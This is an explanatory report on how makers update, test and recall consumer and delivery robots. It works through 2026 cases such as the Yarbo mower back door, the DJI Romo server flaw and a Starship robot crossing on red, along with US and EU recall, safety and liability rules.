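An interrupted update can also leave the robot's motor drivers running different firmware versions. If seven drivers have the new version, five have the old, and the two measure angles on different scales, the same command will move the legs by different amounts. The main computer should therefore check every driver's version number and keep the motors off until they all match.

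A robot should not update while it is moving, because the restart interrupts the control program while the motors may still be following its last instruction. Unpacking a large file can also take processor time from the motion controller. A cautiously designed robot installs updates only when it is on its dock or lying down, with its motors off and enough charge to finish. It then waits for a new order, so that a mower, for example, doesn't resume cutting while someone is kneeling beside it.

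### Trying the update on a few robots first

Some defects get past both the regression tests and the health check. To catch them, the maker can use a staged rollout, sending the update to a small share of its robots and watching them for a while before widening the release. The smaller the first group, the more likely it is that a rare defect won't show up in it.

Suppose the update contains a defect that shows itself in one robot per thousand each week. The chance that a given robot gets through the week without trouble is 0.999, and the chance that at least one robot in the group shows the defect is:

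500 robots: 1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39 per cent

3,000 robots: 1 − 0.999^3,000 ≈ 95 per cent

A one-week trial on 500 robots would miss this defect more often than not. If the trial showed no defect and the maker released the update to all 100,000 robots, about 100 would show it in the following week. Running the trial on the same 500 robots for six weeks gives about the same 95 per cent chance of catching the defect as running it on 3,000 robots for one week, as long as the risk doesn't change with time.

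These figures assume that the maker hears about every failure, so small trials are much more useful when robots report faults automatically. If only one owner in ten reports the failure and the robot's logs don't record it, the 3,000-robot trial has about a 26 per cent chance of producing a report, and the maker would need about 30,000 robots to restore the 95 per cent chance.

The maker also has to recognise the failure as new. If one robot in a thousand already gets stuck each week for ordinary reasons and the defect doubles that rate, the maker would expect six stuck robots among 3,000 instead of three. Without any defect, six or more would still get stuck in about 8 per cent of weeks, so the count is weak evidence of a defect. Among 30,000 robots, the maker would expect 60 instead of 30, a difference that chance could hardly explain. A good trial compares the updated robots with a similar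 group still running the old version during the same week.

The trial groups also have to resemble the fleet. If the defect affects only an older motor board and all the trial robots have the newer one, even a trial of 50,000 robots won't reveal it. Volunteers are a convenient first group but probably have newer robots and better Wi-Fi than most owners.

Staged updates work less well for security repairs. If a stranger can take control of any robot in the fleet, the robots that haven't received the update stay exposed during the trial. The maker then has to weigh a possible new defect against a known one. It can often avoid this choice by closing the security hole on its own servers first, then taking more time to test the new firmware.

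### Two updates that went wrong

In early 2021, owners of iRobot's Roomba i7 and s9 vacuums complained that, after an automatic update, their robots had begun spinning round, bumping into furniture and failing to find their docks. iRobot acknowledged problems for a limited number of owners and said a fix would take several weeks.

The complaints alone don't prove that the update caused the fault in each home, because a robot vacuum can also get lost after someone moves the sofa. The best test would be to return an affected robot to the old version, see whether it recovers, and then reinstall the update. For owners, the long wait for a fix was the larger problem. A wandering vacuum does little harm, but the same delay would be hard to defend for a mower.

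Tesla reacted much faster that October. After it released version 10.3 of its experimental driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving Beta, to a limited group of drivers, some of their cars gave false warnings of a collision ahead, and some also braked without cause. Within about a day, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, announced a temporary return to version 10.2, and Tesla released a corrected version within days. The company attributed the fault to a communication failure between two chips in the car's computer.

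Musk argued, correctly, that no company can test every hardware configuration in every condition internally. That is the best argument for a staged rollout, but it doesn't justify letting customers be the first to encounter a brake defect. A driver behind a car that stops for no reason never agreed to take part in a trial. Tesla limited the damage by acting quickly, which it could do because the symptom was obvious and immediate and the old version was still available. A defect like the mower's, which appears in only one mode and only when someone presses stop, might take months to produce enough complaints for the maker to notice it.

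### Closing a robot to strangers

Yarbo sells a yard robot that can mow lawns and weighs about 200 pounds (90 kilograms). On 7 May 2026, the security researcher Andreas Makris published a report showing that he could take control of these robots over the internet. TechRadar's *Attack of the AI lawnmowers* reports that thousands of them, in more than 30 countries, shared the same administrator password. According to Malwarebytes' *Yarbo responds to robot flaws that could mow down their owners* (2026), an attacker could re-arm the mower after someone pressed its emergency stop. Malwarebytes also writes that Makris had a mower run him over as a demonstration, but it seems to have confused him with Sean Hollister, an editor at The Verge, who describes being run over by one.

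Yarbo's co-founder, Kenneth Kohlmann, replied the next day, accepting the core technical findings and attributing them mainly to "historical design choices" (Yarbo, 2026). The company had already reset the shared passwords and disabled the remote diagnostic tunnels, hidden connections that let its staff reach a mower. It promised the first updates within a week.

Disabling the tunnels was a good interim measure because owners didn't need them for mowing, and Yarbo could do at least part of the work on its own servers, without waiting for each mower to install anything. Resetting the passwords added less security, because a new password that every mower shares fails like the old one once someone extracts it, which is why Yarbo described the reset as temporary.

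Yarbo made the permanent repair in stages. In its first progress report, it announced that it had retired the old passwords, destroyed the shared credentials for the tunnels and removed fixed credentials from its phone app. Mowers would install the update automatically in about 30 minutes once they were online. Credentials unique to each mower were still in development, and Yarbo announced them in a second report, as part of firmware version 3.13.11. Each mower now uses its own certificate to obtain short-lived credentials, and the servers pass on commands only from people authorized to use that mower.

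An update of this kind has to change programs that ordinary updates leave alone. AHA!, a group of security researchers, reports in its advisory *CVE-2026-7413* that the back door in version 2.3.9 can survive both a factory reset and ordinary firmware updates. According to Yarbo, the mowers had a monitoring function that restored certain deleted files, which was meant to protect against accidental damage, and the remote-access program could also restart itself. If a repair deleted the program but left the monitor running, the monitor might restore it.

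Yarbo also changed its plan for the tunnel. It first planned to keep remote access, limited to authorised staff and with the owner's consent, and Malwarebytes criticised it for not letting owners opt out. Hollister (2026) reports in *Yarbo remove robot lawn mower backdoor* that Kohlmann then pledged to remove the back door completely and let customers decide whether to install the feature at all. This is the better design because an attacker can't use a program that isn't installed. But Yarbo did not confirm in either progress report that the tunnel program had been removed from the mowers.

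Yarbo also did not mention the emergency stop in those reports. The new checks determine who may send a command, but a command from the owner, or from a thief with the owner's phone, might still re-arm the blades after someone in the garden has pressed stop. A safer rule would allow a restart only from a button on the machine.

All the evidence that the repair worked comes from Yarbo, and nobody outside the company appears to have published a retest, though one would not be difficult to do. A tester with two mowers could install version 3.13.11 on both and try to command one with the other's credentials. The tester could then look for the tunnel program, restart the mower and look again, and finally press the emergency stop and try to re-arm the blades remotely.

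Some mowers may never get the repair. Yarbo told owners that they could keep their machines offline without losing their warranty, and connect them briefly when the update was ready. An offline mower is safe from strangers on the internet, but if its owner reconnects it a year later, it will run the old firmware until the update finishes. The servers should therefore give an outdated mower access only to the update.

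DJI, the Chinese drone maker, fixed a similar problem with its Romo robot vacuum faster. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his own Romo with a game controller. He obtained the token that identified him to DJI's servers as his vacuum's owner, but the servers also treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 others in 24 countries, according to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*. He could see through their cameras and listen through their microphones. SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums* gives the number as 6,700 and adds that he could control them.

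DJI told Popular Science that an internal review had found the flaw in late January 2026. It released a first patch on 8 February and completed a second on 10 February, and owners did not have to do anything. Because the flaw was in what the servers allowed, changing the servers could protect every Romo at once, including any that were switched off. DJI's statement mentions no interim measure for the week or two between discovery and the first patch. DJI could have suspended remote video in the meantime, though this would have annoyed owners who use it.

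The Romo case has something close to an independent retest. On 11 February, an X user named Gonzague wrote that he could confirm DJI had fixed the vulnerability. His post doesn't describe a test, so it is weaker evidence than a published attempt to repeat Azdoufal's access, but Gonzague had no obvious reason to reassure DJI's customers. The post covers only that vulnerability, and SlashGear reported that other concerns remained after the updates, including a way to view video without the security PIN. DJI later paid a researcher a reward, reportedly $30,000 to Azdoufal, but didn't make clear which discovery it was for.

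### Starship's red light

The makers of the mower and the vacuum knew what was wrong before they sent out a fix. Starship Technologies, an Estonian company whose small delivery robots travel on pavements, promised a fix while it was still looking for the cause. Its robots aren't consumer products, but a household robot's maker could easily have to decide whether to do the same after an accident.

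At about 6 p.m. on 26 October 2026, a Starship delivery robot entered a crossing in Tallinn against a red light and collided with a city bus. Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026) reports that standing passengers fell when the driver braked suddenly. Starship called such cases extremely rare and changed its delivery route to avoid the junction while it investigated, according to the Russian-language report *Робот Starship попал в аварию и «сбежал» с места ДТП* (2026).

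That same week, ERR News' *Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety* quoted the company's head of operations, Pepe Aaviksoo, on the repair. He said the internal investigation was still under way, but that the robot was largely software-based and the improvements would be mainly in software.

The bus company said the robot had left the scene. Aaviksoo replied that the robot had contacted Starship's office team, which moved it off the road, and that it then waited by the kerb for about ten minutes. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, notes that Starship bases its account on telemetry, the data the robot sends to the company. The register links to press reports but not to any regulator or court documents. Starship could support its account by publishing the telemetry.

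Starship later gave a fuller explanation. According to El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene*, Aaviksoo said that darkness and a lit billboard behind the traffic lights may have confused the robot, and that the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up from its position. The robot's light sensor had not worked properly, and the lack of oncoming vehicles may have influenced its decision to cross.

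These causes call for different repairs. If the robot mistook the vehicles' green light for its own, engineers could store the position of each signal on the robot's map, or retrain the program that recognises signals with more night scenes. If an empty road counted in favour of crossing, they should change that rule, because a robot has no reason to cross on red, even when the road looks quiet. The remark about the light sensor could refer to the program that recognises traffic lights, which an update could correct across the fleet, or to a broken part. If a part broke, that robot needs a new sensor, and the others need a check that keeps them off the road when the sensor fails. Aaviksoo said early on, before the company had finished investigating, that the improvements would be mainly in software, and he may turn out to be right.

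There is a reasonable case for acting early, because Starship's several thousand robots around the world keep crossing roads while the engineers work. Avoiding the junction was the right first step, since it was quick, easy to reverse and possible without knowing the cause. But it protected only one junction, and other crossings have billboards too.

A more cautious rule could have let the robots cross at a signal only when they had positively identified a green pedestrian light, and had them ask the office team for help otherwise. With invented numbers, if 2,000 robots each made 20 such crossings a day and asked for help at one in 50, the team would receive 800 requests a day. This would add significantly to the team's work, and the rule would still fail when a robot was confident but wrong about the light.

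Releasing a specific repair before the diagnosis is harder to justify. If Starship had retrained the recognition program when the main cause was a broken sensor, it would have reopened the junction with the danger still there. The engineers should first replay the robot's recordings from the crash through the new software to check that it would now stop the robot from crossing. Passing that test would show only that they had corrected one scene at one junction, so they would have to test many others. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the robots cross on red less than once in 10,000 crossings, they would need about 30,000 test crossings without an error. Starship doesn't appear to have published such a test, or the date of an update.

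The three repairs of 2026 compare as follows.

| | Yarbo mowers | DJI Romo | Starship robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Researcher's report, 7 May | Internal review in late January, according to DJI | Collision, 26 October |
| Interim measure | Tunnels disabled and passwords reset by 8 May | None announced | Junction avoided |
| Repair | Two phases of updates | Patches on 8 and 10 February | Software changes announced |
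| Public evidence that it worked | Yarbo's own reports | One outsider's post | None |

DJI has the shortest time from discovery to repair, but the times in the table aren't a fair basis for ranking the makers. DJI chose its own starting date, and a permission error on a server is easier to correct than the way a robot interprets traffic lights at night. The last row is the weakest for all three, because owners can usually find out that an update exists but have much more trouble finding out whether it worked.

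### Why retraining can break what worked

Regression tests matter even more when the update contains a retrained policy. Correcting the stop routine in ordinary code may leave the steering routine untouched, but a learned policy uses the same weights for many movements, so changing them to correct one can alter others.

An invented policy with only two weights, a and b, shows how this happens. It sets how hard a robot pushes with one leg:

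push = a × tilt + b × turning speed

The old weights are a = 10 and b = 4. When the robot gets up, tilt and turning speed are both 1, so the push is 14, which is hard enough to hurt a bystander. The engineers want a push of 8, so they retrain the policy only on getting up. Because the two inputs are equal, training lowers both weights by 3, to 7 and 1. The push is now 8, but the robot also pushes less hard in a stumble, when it needs a push of 20 to stay upright.

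The engineers notice the falls and retrain again, this time on both situations. The weights 10 and −2 satisfy both exactly, but the training does not include turning on the spot.

| Situation | Tilt | Turning speed | Old weights | First retraining | Second retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting up | 1 | 1 | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| Stumbling | 2 | 0 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| Turning on the spot | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | −2 |

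After the second retraining, the leg pushes the wrong way whenever the robot turns on the spot. Both of the engineers' tests pass because neither covers turning on the spot. A real policy has far more weights, so training has more ways to satisfy every test at once, but the policy also has many more situations to get wrong. The robot-arm model, for example, lost most of its original skill after its researchers added mirrored scenes.

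The usual remedy is to include the old situations in the new training. Finding a rare regression still takes many trials, for the same reason as in the staged rollout. If the new weights make the robot fall in one stop out of a thousand, 500 simulated stops will probably miss the problem and 3,000 will probably reveal it. A swap test with the old and new weights can then show whether the policy or the surrounding code is responsible.

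Fixed limits outside the policy give some protection against regressions that nobody has tested for. Suppose a separate program caps the leg's push at 10. It would reduce the old policy's kick of 14 to 10. The cap holds whatever the policy's weights are, so engineers don't have to establish it again after each retraining. But it also reduces the push of 20 that prevents a fall. The program could apply the cap only while the robot's body is close to the floor, which would protect bystanders while the robot gets up and still allow the full push when it stumbles. This protection would then depend on a correct reading of the body's height.

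A cap also doesn't correct the push of −2, which is small but in the wrong direction. Such limits bound the harm a policy can do but don't make it competent. They work best in the motor drivers or on a separate safety chip, where an update to the policy can't change them by accident.

### What an update cannot repair

Software can't restore a worn brake, a cracked gear or a dead sensor, but an update can sometimes make the robot safer until someone replaces the part. For example, a mower whose brakes have lost half their strength needs twice the distance to stop from the same speed. Because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, an update could restore the original distance by reducing the mower's speed to about 71 per cent of what it was (1 ÷ √2). The mower would then take about 40 per cent longer to cut the lawn, which may be acceptable for a few weeks until the brakes are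 replaced.

Other defects come from missing hardware, which an update can't add. New software can't make a robot avoid people if it has no sensor that detects them, or give a watchdog its own clock if the only clock belongs to the processor that freezes. If the stop button is wired only to the main computer, the maker would have to add a switch that cuts the motor current to make the button independent. That means recalling the robot to a workshop, sending a technician or posting a part that the owner can fit.

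Some robots need a physical repair because of the update itself. If a motor driver has lost its bootloader, or a faulty version has disabled the Wi-Fi and the robot no longer has the previous version to return to, the maker cannot fix the robot over the network. Owners could fix many of these robots without sending them to a workshop if the robots had a port for loading signed software from a memory stick.

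## Recall files and legal duties: what makers must report and repair

A maker could correct 100,000 robots overnight without telling anyone outside the company what was wrong, but product safety law limits this secrecy. In the United States, a company must report to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably suggests that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that it poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. If a recall follows, the commission publishes a notice with the hazard, the number of units and the remedy, which may be a refund, a new part or a software update.

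### Robots in the US recall records

A general web search for CPSC notices, using the terms below, found no recall of a consumer robot for moving by itself or ignoring a command because of a software error.

| Product | Words searched with it |
|---|---|
| Robotic lawn mower | software, firmware, unexpected movement |
| Robot vacuum | fire, unexpected start |
| Drone or quadcopter | software, firmware, loses power, loses control |
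| Robot | software, unexpectedly move, unexpectedly accelerate |

The search did not include the CPSC's own database, so it may have missed cases. It also did not cover Safety Gate, the EU's alert system for dangerous products, so it supports no conclusions about Europe.

Robots are rare in recent recall notices. CPSC's *Recall List* has 40 entries from 29 October to 19 November 2026, and the only one called a robot is a magnetic toy figure whose magnets a child could swallow.

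Most of the robot recalls the search found concern fire. CPSC's *Aiper Seagull Pro Cordless Robotic Pool Vacuum Cleaners Recalled* (2025) covers about 32,660 pool cleaners with an adapter that can overheat. CPSC's *Wybotics Recalls Robotic Pool Vacuums Due to Burn and Fire Hazards* (2026) covers about 5,000 with a battery that can also overheat. CPSC's *STIHL Incorporated Recalls Docking Stations Sold with STIHL iMOW Robotic Lawn Mowers* (2023) covers docking stations with a circuit board that can short-circuit when it gets damp.

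Husqvarna recalled about 1,400 robot mowers because their batteries could overheat. The company had received five reports, two of them of fires. According to CPSC's *Husqvarna Recalls All-Wheel Drive Robotic Lawnmowers Due to Fire Hazard* (2022), Husqvarna updated the mowers' software over the air and also replaced the battery in any mower that had been through more than 1,200 charging cycles. The British consumer organisation Which? describes what appears to be the same problem in *Husqvarna robot lawn mowers pose a risk of fire* and attributes it to the charging pattern. A software repair can therefore leave a public record with a date and a unit count, if the company and the regulator treat it as a recall.

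The closest case to a robot failing to stop is a much older one, involving about 530 LawnBott mowers whose blades kept turning when someone lifted the machine off the ground (CPSC, 2008). The notice offers a repair but doesn't name software as the cause. A missing lift sensor, a bad connection or a faulty program could have caused this hazard.

GoPro recalled its Karma drone within days of putting it on sale, after random power failures made some fall out of the sky. *GoPro Recalls Karma Drones After Power Failure* (Murison, 2016) reports that about 2,500 had been sold. GoPro later blamed the latch that held the battery in place, so the fault was probably mechanical. The search found no CPSC notice for this recall, so these results can omit even well-publicised recalls of consumer robots.

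### A balancing machine with a software fault

The Segway, a two-wheeled transporter that balances under a standing rider, isn't a robot, but its defect is the best match for those in this field. When the rider goes too fast, the speed limiter tilts the machine back. If the rider came off at that moment and got back on quickly, the wheels could suddenly reverse and throw the rider off. CPSC's *Segway Inc. Announces Recall to Repair Segway Personal Transporters* (2006) covers about 23,500 machines and mentions six reports, with injuries to the head and wrist. The remedy was a free software upgrade.

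The American notice doesn't give the cause. The Australian notice for the same recall, from Product Safety Australia, attributes the reverse torque to "a software issue" under certain rare conditions. Anyone counting software defects from the American notice alone would have to guess the cause from the remedy. That guess could be wrong, since the Husqvarna recall had a software remedy for a battery hazard.

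Other recalls involve the same loss of control in simpler machines. CPSC's *Horizon Hobby Recalls Spektrum Receivers Used with Model Airplane Gliders* (2010) covers about 3,500 radio receivers in the US that could lose contact with the handset within normal range. The company replaced them although nobody had reported an incident. In CPSC's *Stanley Black & Decker Recalls DeWALT Battery Walk-Behind Mowers*, the firm had ten reports of mowers that kept running after the user let go of the handle, and one of a mower that started without its key and cut someone's finger. The mower recall shows that regulators treat a failure to stop as grounds for a recall, at least for machines with blades.

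### What the Zoox and Waymo filings add

Robotaxis aren't consumer robots, but their makers file longer reports with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, and these include a chronology of events and decisions.

Amazon subsidiary Zoox recalled 105 vehicles in July 2026 after a single incident. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), an empty Zoox vehicle encountered heavy smoke on 20 June and entered a fire scene that nobody had marked off with cones. It braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed with guidance from a remote worker. Nobody was hurt. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that, the week before the recall became public, the top US car safety official had complained of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency crews.

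Waymo's recall covers 3,871 vehicles that entered, or could have entered, closed sections of freeway. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April, when vehicles drove past signs closing a ramp, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when they drove between cones closing a lane.

| | Zoox | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 105 | 3,871 |
| Events listed | 1 | 13 |
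| First event | 20 June | 11 April |
| Decision to recall | 7 July | 8 June |
| Fleet update | Released 15 July | Complete by 29 June |
| "Description of the cause" | Blank | Blank |

The last row is surprising because the form has a field for the cause and both companies say they investigated root causes. Zoox's defect description, that the software may not detect and respond to heavy smoke, only restates what the vehicle did. The engineers may have left smoke out of the training data, or the software may have detected the smoke and then lost the information through a coding error. These faults would need different repairs, and readers can't tell from the filing which one occurred.

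Waymo describes its defect in more detail. According to the filing, the software gave too much priority to avoiding other dangers on the freeway "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. The first fault resembles the invented mower's arbitration error. Because of the "and/or", it is unclear how many of the 13 events involved each fault. The remedy addresses both and also makes a vehicle slow down if it may be in a construction zone.

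The dates in Waymo's filing also show how an interim measure can fail. After the April events, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its vehicles recognised and responded to closures. Then seven vehicles entered closed lanes on one day in May. This time Waymo kept the restrictions until it had found and addressed the root causes, and returned to freeways on 25 June, nine days after it began updating the vehicles. A household robot's maker also risks a repeat of the fault if it lifts a restriction before it knows the cause.

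Reading only the early version of a recall filing can leave the impression that vehicles are still waiting for a repair. NHTSA's copy of Waymo's 17 June filing describes the remedy as still to come, but the July version dates the first updates to 16 June. NHTSA's copy of Zoox's first filing, from 8 July, describes a planned software update that the later version lists as released.

Neither company includes test results for its new software, and both wrote their own account of what happened. These filings are still much better evidence than a viral video, because each company has put its name to dates, numbers and a description of the defect that the regulator can check.

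In May 2026 Waymo also recalled vehicles that, on faster roads, might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) notes that all the affected vehicles had already received an interim remedy. In 2025 Zoox finished its repair before it decided to file. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) records new software on 16 and 17 April and committee meetings about the recall on 17 and 23 April. By then the vehicles were back in service. If Zoox had decided not to file, the defect might not have appeared in the recall records, and a maker of household robots could be in the same position after any successful update.

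### Why few recalls do not show few defects

A company can report only what it knows about, and software faults are easy to miss. A burnt battery leaves physical evidence, but a robot that ignored a stop command usually works again after a restart. This probably explains part of why there are many recalls for fires and none for faulty movement.

Some invented numbers show how few reports a serious defect might produce. If 100,000 mowers each receive 100 stop orders a year and ignore one order in 10,000, and one ignored stop in 500 injures somebody:

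100,000 mowers × 100 orders ÷ 10,000 = 1,000 ignored stops a year

1,000 ignored stops ÷ 500 = 2 injuries a year

If only half of the injured owners contact the maker, the maker hears of one injury a year, and the machine involved passes every test when it reaches the workshop. The other 998 owners may press the button again and think no more about it.

Many defects also fall below the legal threshold. The Roombas that couldn't find their docks after a 2021 update were annoying, but a vacuum bumping into a table leg is hardly a substantial hazard. When a company reports a possible defect, US law generally keeps the report confidential unless a recall or another formal step follows. CPSC may therefore know of movement defects that outsiders can't count.

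The absence of recalls is some evidence that faulty software in household robots has not badly hurt many Americans. Serious injuries are the most likely to reach a lawyer, a journalist or the regulator, so if there had been many, the search would probably have found at least one recall. But most robots in homes are too small to cause such injuries, so the record of robot vacuums is a poor basis for predicting whether heavier humanoids will hurt people.

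### What the EU will require of machines from January 2027

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. Its Annex III lists the requirements a machine must meet before a maker can sell it, and section 1.2.1 covers control systems.

Several of the defects described earlier would breach that section. Neither a hardware fault nor an error in the control logic may lead to a hazardous situation. A machine "shall not be prevented from stopping if the stop command has already been given". A failed wireless connection must not create a hazard, so a robot that keeps following the last command from a dead phone would not comply.

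The next sections add rules for stop controls. A stop has priority over a start, and the emergency stop must work in every operating mode. Releasing the emergency stop may permit a restart but must not cause one. Malwarebytes reported that a stranger could re-arm a Yarbo mower over the internet after someone had pressed the emergency stop button. Such a mower would probably fail this test.

The regulation does not settle how to stop a robot that has to balance. An emergency stop must act as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", but a standing humanoid could fall if its power is cut. The regulation allows the stop to trigger protective movements where necessary, so a controlled crouch could comply. Designers would still have to show that the crouch works when the software is failing.

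Section 1.2.1 adds requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with some autonomy. They must stay within their defined task and space, and "it shall be possible at all times to correct the machinery or related product" to maintain its inherent safety.

The regulation defines 38 terms, but "self-evolving" isn't one of them, so the scope of this clause is uncertain. On a narrow reading, it covers only machines that keep learning after the sale. The ordinary sense of "evolving" and the section's mention of a "learning phase" support this reading. A G1 whose weights change only when Unitree sends an update would fall outside the clause. On a broad reading, it covers any behaviour that came from machine learning. This fits the clause's purpose better, since a robot with fixed weights can kick a bystander just as hard as one that is still learning.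 Makers will need official guidance or a court ruling to know which reading applies.

The clause also leaves "correct" undefined. An overnight update can correct a robot, but it comes too late for someone who is in the robot's way now. The clause most naturally means that the design must always leave a way to intervene, whether through new weights, a limit outside the policy or a person who takes over. A robot left unreachable by a failed update would probably not satisfy "at all times".

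Under Article 10, a maker that has reason to believe its machine breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it. If the machine also presents a risk, the maker must immediately tell the national authorities what is wrong and what it has done about it. A maker that fixed a dangerous stop defect with an update but didn't tell the authorities would therefore break the law, even if the update worked.

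Such an update would not be a recall in the European sense. The regulation defines a recall as a measure to get the product back from its user, while American regulators use the word for software updates that install without owners noticing. Comparing recall counts would therefore make European robots look better than American ones, even if their defects were the same.

New rules on records should help investigators. Machines must keep a log of safety software versions and interventions for five years after each upload. Self-evolving machines whose safety functions depend on software must also keep data on safety-related decisions for a year. National authorities can demand these records, and the source code if they need it to check compliance. The logs are only for checking compliance, so the owner of a faulty robot has no right under this section to read them.

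A 2026 amending law, the AI Omnibus, moves the AI requirements for machinery into delegated acts, which are detailed rules that the European Commission adopts later. So the specific AI duties for a learned walking policy are still unsettled, but the general rules on stopping and control apply on schedule.

### Vacuums, mowers and humanoids

The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment already covers them. The exclusion clearly applies to a robot vacuum with Wi-Fi, so the vacuum doesn't have to meet the regulation's requirement to be correctable at all times. It still has to be safe under the radio equipment rules, and the EU's general product safety law applies to risks those rules don't cover.

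A robot mower is treated differently, which makes some sense because it has a blade. In the Commission's guidance on the older machinery law, "household appliances" means equipment for housekeeping, such as cleaning and cooking, while electric garden machines count as machinery. If that reading carries over to the new regulation, mowers must meet all the requirements above.

Humanoid robots are hard to classify. Under the guidance's wording, one sold to fold laundry and load the dishwasher seems to be a household appliance, while the same machine sold to developers or to a company that puts on shows seems to be machinery. A 35-kilogram robot could therefore escape the detailed rules on control systems because of how its maker describes its purpose. That would be a poor result, because a robot's size, strength and risk of falling on people matter far more to safety than whether it does housework.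 Until the Commission clarifies the point, a careful maker would design a household humanoid to the machinery rules.

The regulation excludes drones where aviation law covers the same risks. It also exempts machines built specially for temporary research use in laboratories, so a prototype like the one in the Shaoxing video might not have to comply even if the laboratory were in Europe. At trade fairs and demonstrations, exhibitors may show machines that don't comply if they display a sign saying so and protect the people present. This rule is meant to keep people from standing within reach of a robot, as several of the children hurt at shows in China did.

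### Reporting attacks and compensating the injured

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers robots that connect to a network, including the vacuums that the Machinery Regulation leaves out. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an actively exploited vulnerability in their product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The early deadlines for severe security incidents are similar.

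A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if a malicious actor has used it. Andreas Makris took control of Yarbo mowers to demonstrate a weakness, and Sammy Azdoufal reached thousands of DJI vacuums while trying to steer his own. It is not clear that either discovery would have triggered a report under the current rules. An ordinary bug that makes a robot ignore its stop button would usually not count as an actively exploited vulnerability either. The act's wider duties start in December 2027 and include security updates for a support period of normally at least five years.

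Compensation falls under a different law, the revised Product Liability Directive, which EU countries have to put into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies to products that reach the market after that date. The directive treats software as a product and holds makers liable for harm caused by a missing safety update if supplying the update was within their control.

The most important change for robot owners is that a court must presume a product was defective if the injured person shows that an "obvious malfunction" caused the harm during reasonably foreseeable use. The maker can rebut the presumption. Jean Bookout's lawyers needed experts who spent about 18 months with access to Toyota's code and still could not identify the defect with certainty. Under the directive, someone injured by a robot mower that kept driving after a stop command might need to prove only that it did so and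 that this caused the injury.

Much will depend on what counts as an "obvious" malfunction. A humanoid that flings its limbs about on the floor probably qualifies. One that kicks a child during a martial-arts routine may be doing exactly what its program specifies, and the family would have to argue that a robot that can't detect a child in front of it is defective by design. They may get help from another presumption, which applies when a maker fails to disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, such as the robot's logs.

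The directive doesn't require anyone to decide whether a harmful movement came from a coding error or a learned tendency. That suits the injured person, but it means engineers may learn little from a court judgment about what to repair.

### The American restriction on foreign-made robots

On 28 July 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorises devices that use radio, added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its list of equipment that threatens national security. New models of these devices can't get the authorisation they need for sale in the US unless the Department of War grants a conditional approval. According to the FCC (2026), owners can keep using their robots, and shops can keep selling models it has already authorised.

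The FCC gives humanoids and robot dogs as examples, but the category also includes most robot vacuums and mowers. According to Consumer Reports' *What the FCC Ban on Foreign-Made Robot Vacuums Means for U.S. Consumers*, it covers any mobile robot that weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms) with its dock and can navigate, avoid obstacles and work under remote control. To count as domestic, a robot must be made in the US with domestic parts worth more than 65 per cent of the total cost of its components, so a robot that an American company makes in an Asian factory is foreign.

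The listing would also have stopped software updates for robots already in people's homes, because FCC rules no longer allow changes to listed equipment. The agency issued a waiver the same day to prevent this. FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) lets previously authorised robots receive software and firmware updates "that mitigate harm to U.S. consumers" until at least 1 January 2029. These include security patches and anything that keeps the device working. A correction to a stop routine clearly qualifies, but a new feature such as a dance might not. The notice doesn't explain how the waiver applies to an update that contains both.

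The waiver covers only software and firmware, so a maker might need approval to add an independent stop switch to an existing foreign-made model, even though the switch would make the robot safer.

The government's reasons are partly about controllability. The security agencies behind the decision warn that foreign actors could use networked robots to spy on Americans or "remotely commandeer" them, and that dependence on foreign suppliers could disrupt the economy. The concern about foreign actors is realistic, because outsiders gained access to fleets of Yarbo mowers and DJI vacuums in 2026 without any government's help.

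It's unclear whether the restriction would make robots more secure. Justin Stewart, who works on digital security at Consumer Reports, points out that the application for conditional approval covers corporate structure, the supply chain and plans to manufacture in the US, but not encryption or authentication. An American manufacturer could repeat the mistakes that exposed Yarbo's mowers and DJI's vacuums. The restriction would reduce a foreign government's leverage over suppliers, but an owner worried about strangers getting into their robot would gain more from a rule requiring every robot to have its own credentials.

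The restriction may even leave some homes less secure. Shops can keep selling an old model with a known weakness, while its maker needs approval to introduce a better-designed successor. Owners might also stop receiving updates after 1 January 2029, as Stacey Higginbotham of Consumer Reports warns. The FCC may well extend that date, since it has already moved the equivalent deadline for foreign-made drones from 2027 to 2029. If it doesn't, a maker that discovers a dangerous defect in a robot's stop function in 2029 could owe its American customers a remedy under consumer safety law while FCC rules block a software update, the cheapest and fastest remedy.
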